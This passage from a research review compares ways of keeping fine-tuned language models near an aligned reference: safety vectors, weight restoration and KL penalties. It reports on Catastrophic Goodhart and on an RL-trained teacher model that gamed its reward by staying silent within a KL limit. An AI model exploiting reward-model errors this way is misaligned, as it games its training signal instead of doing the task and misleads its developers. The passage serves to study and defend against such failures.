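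*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in different ways. A defence that lowers the overall rate might therefore leave one kind unchanged.

### Restoring refusals from an aligned model's weights

Developers can also try to repair a disposition after fine-tuning. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started with Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned it on harmless data in Chinese, Hindi and English, and on code and mathematics. They also made a deliberately unsafe copy of the chat model. Subtracting the unsafe copy's weights from the chat model's weights gave them a "safety vector", and they added half of it to each fine-tuned model:

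repaired = fine-tuned + 0.5 × (aligned − unsafe).

On three existing sets of harmful questions, the method reduced the average share of unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 18.6 to 5.1 percent after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent after full fine-tuning. The models kept most of their performance on the new tasks. The method also worked on a fourth set, but the researchers had used 100 questions from that set to make the unsafe copy, so the other three are a fairer test.

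Adding the safety vector is meant to restore safe behavior without changing what else the model learned in fine-tuning, whereas averaging with the original model shrinks everything that fine-tuning added. Adding the vector works only if the safe and unsafe copies differ mostly in safety.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, instead restored a small subset of weights to their original values. They used a few hundred harmful prompts to find the weights that would best recover the original model's internal response to such prompts. They then undid some of these changes to protect performance on the new task. They tested 125 models, made by fine-tuning five chat models on five tasks with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. The share of 700 harmful questions that the models answered harmfully fell from 33.25 to 1.74 percent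 on average, while task performance fell by 2.93 percent.

Most of the repaired damage came from the harmful data. With clean data, Mistral 7B's rate rose from 11.7 percent to as much as 21.3 percent, but the other four models' rates hardly changed. The repair therefore worked mainly on models that had learned to answer harmful requests, rather than on models that had drifted during ordinary training.

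Other studies suggest that the original disposition can still be recovered. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights and reports much better safety with no further training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the probabilities that a repaired Qwen model and the original assigned to a set of example answers. The correlation reached 0.996 on harmful examples but rose from 0.014 to only 0.460 on ordinary ones, so the repair restored the original behaviour on harmful requests without undoing all of the fine-tuning.

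These repairs mostly restore refusals of requests that people easily recognise as harmful. Restoring these refusals doesn't show whether a model gives its honest judgement on a difficult question. The repairs also need a reference that already behaves as the developer wants, and developers who rely on weak labels usually don't have one.

### When rare errors make a KL penalty fail

Theory explains why a small KL divergence from a good reference may still permit bad behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward for a response as

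U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. They ask what happens when training maximises U under a KL penalty. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose the original model's chance of getting a reward above x is 1/x³, so its rewards are heavy-tailed. A new model behaves like the original 99 percent of the time but gives responses with rewards above 1,000 the other 1 percent. Its average reward rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gives responses with rewards above a million, but only once in 100,000 responses, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With even rarer and more extreme responses, the divergence approaches zero.

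If the chance of a reward above x falls exponentially, as e^−x, the first of these changes raises the average by 10 and requires a divergence of 9.9. The second also raises it by 10 and requires a divergence of almost exactly 10. Looking for more extreme responses no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models achieve arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original model and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty on divergence increases true value, without limit if true value is unbounded.

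They then tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. Even a search for unusually high-scoring text found little to exploit in Starling 7B-alpha. If a model gave the best text from that search in 1 percent of its responses, the divergence would be about 13 and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavier tails.

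Independence is the less realistic condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, but the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they are larger than the usual differences in quality. The highest-scoring responses are therefore nearly all mediocre ones whose scores were raised by error. Selecting for still higher scores would never raise quality far beyond one standard deviation above average. A labeller's preference for long answers also violates independence, because the error then depends on the response.

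The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will produce them. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure, though it could also distort the goal where very large gains matter.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem. A base model predicts what people would write, so a trained model can stay close to it and still do things a trusted person never would. Suppose a model that imitates a trusted person gives a probability of 0.001 to a harmful action the person would never take. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001. But the trained model's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the person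 never would.

The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator must allow that the person may behave as usual until some new kind of event happens, and then do whatever maximises reward. No past behaviour can refute this, because the event has never happened. If the imitator gives this possibility a weight w, a model that adopts the new behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most log(1/w), which is about 10 when w is 1 in 22,000. This limit applies to the total divergence over all of the model's later behaviour.

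Cohen and colleagues prove that w cannot be very small if a short computer program can describe both the reward and the new event. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

They looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, whose base model served as the KL reference and also played a student. They trained a model to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive, and fixed the total KL divergence allowed for each conversation at 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies from the student, and the reward model scored these as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, and staying silent after that added very little.

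Another language model compared these conversations with ones in which the original model played the teacher. It preferred the trained teacher in only 15.3 percent of pairs when the total divergence was limited to 10, and in 11.3 percent when the limit was 20. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the same total limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

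The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour, but the researchers did not show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. Their proof is also limited to an ideal reasoner that no computer can run.

They propose a more cautious reference, built from several plausible models of the trusted person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the reference gives it 0, so any system with a finite divergence from the reference must avoid that action. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of the plausible models describes the person correctly, a system that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay close to the person's behavior. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a reference.

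Both theoretical results concern policy optimisation, in which training searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. A student that fits weak labels learns to reproduce given answers instead, so these results don't contradict the success of the KL penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment. They become relevant when developers use a weakly supervised reward model to train an assistant, because the labeller's errors are then part of the reward that training maximises.

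The table compares the main results by what each study measured.

| Method | Reference model | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight average (Hu and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B, base model | Skill: accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Rose from 39.8 to 44.1 percent |
| Equal weight average (Hu and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B, base model | Disposition: ToxiGen safety score | Fell from 86.4 to 43.3 |
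| Feature penalty (Le and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Information: probe accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | 60.0 percent, against 55.1 without it |
| KL penalty (Kaczér and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Disposition: misaligned answers | 1.6 percent, against 18.8 without it |
| Feature penalty (Kaczér and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Disposition: misaligned answers | 18.8 percent with or without it |
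| Penalty on 20 latents (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Disposition: misaligned answers | 93 percent fewer, but they return with long training |
| Safety vector after LoRA (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Disposition: unsafe answers | Fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percent |
| Copying weights back (Yang, Tao and colleagues) | Five chat models | Disposition: harmful answers | Fell from 33.25 to 1.74 percent |
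| KL limit of 20 in reinforcement learning (Cohen and colleagues) | Mixtral-8x7B, base model | Disposition: quality of teaching | Better than the reference in 11.3 percent of pairs |
| KL penalty with heavy-tailed errors (Kwa and colleagues) | Any | True value of responses, by proof | Reward can rise without limit while true value does not |
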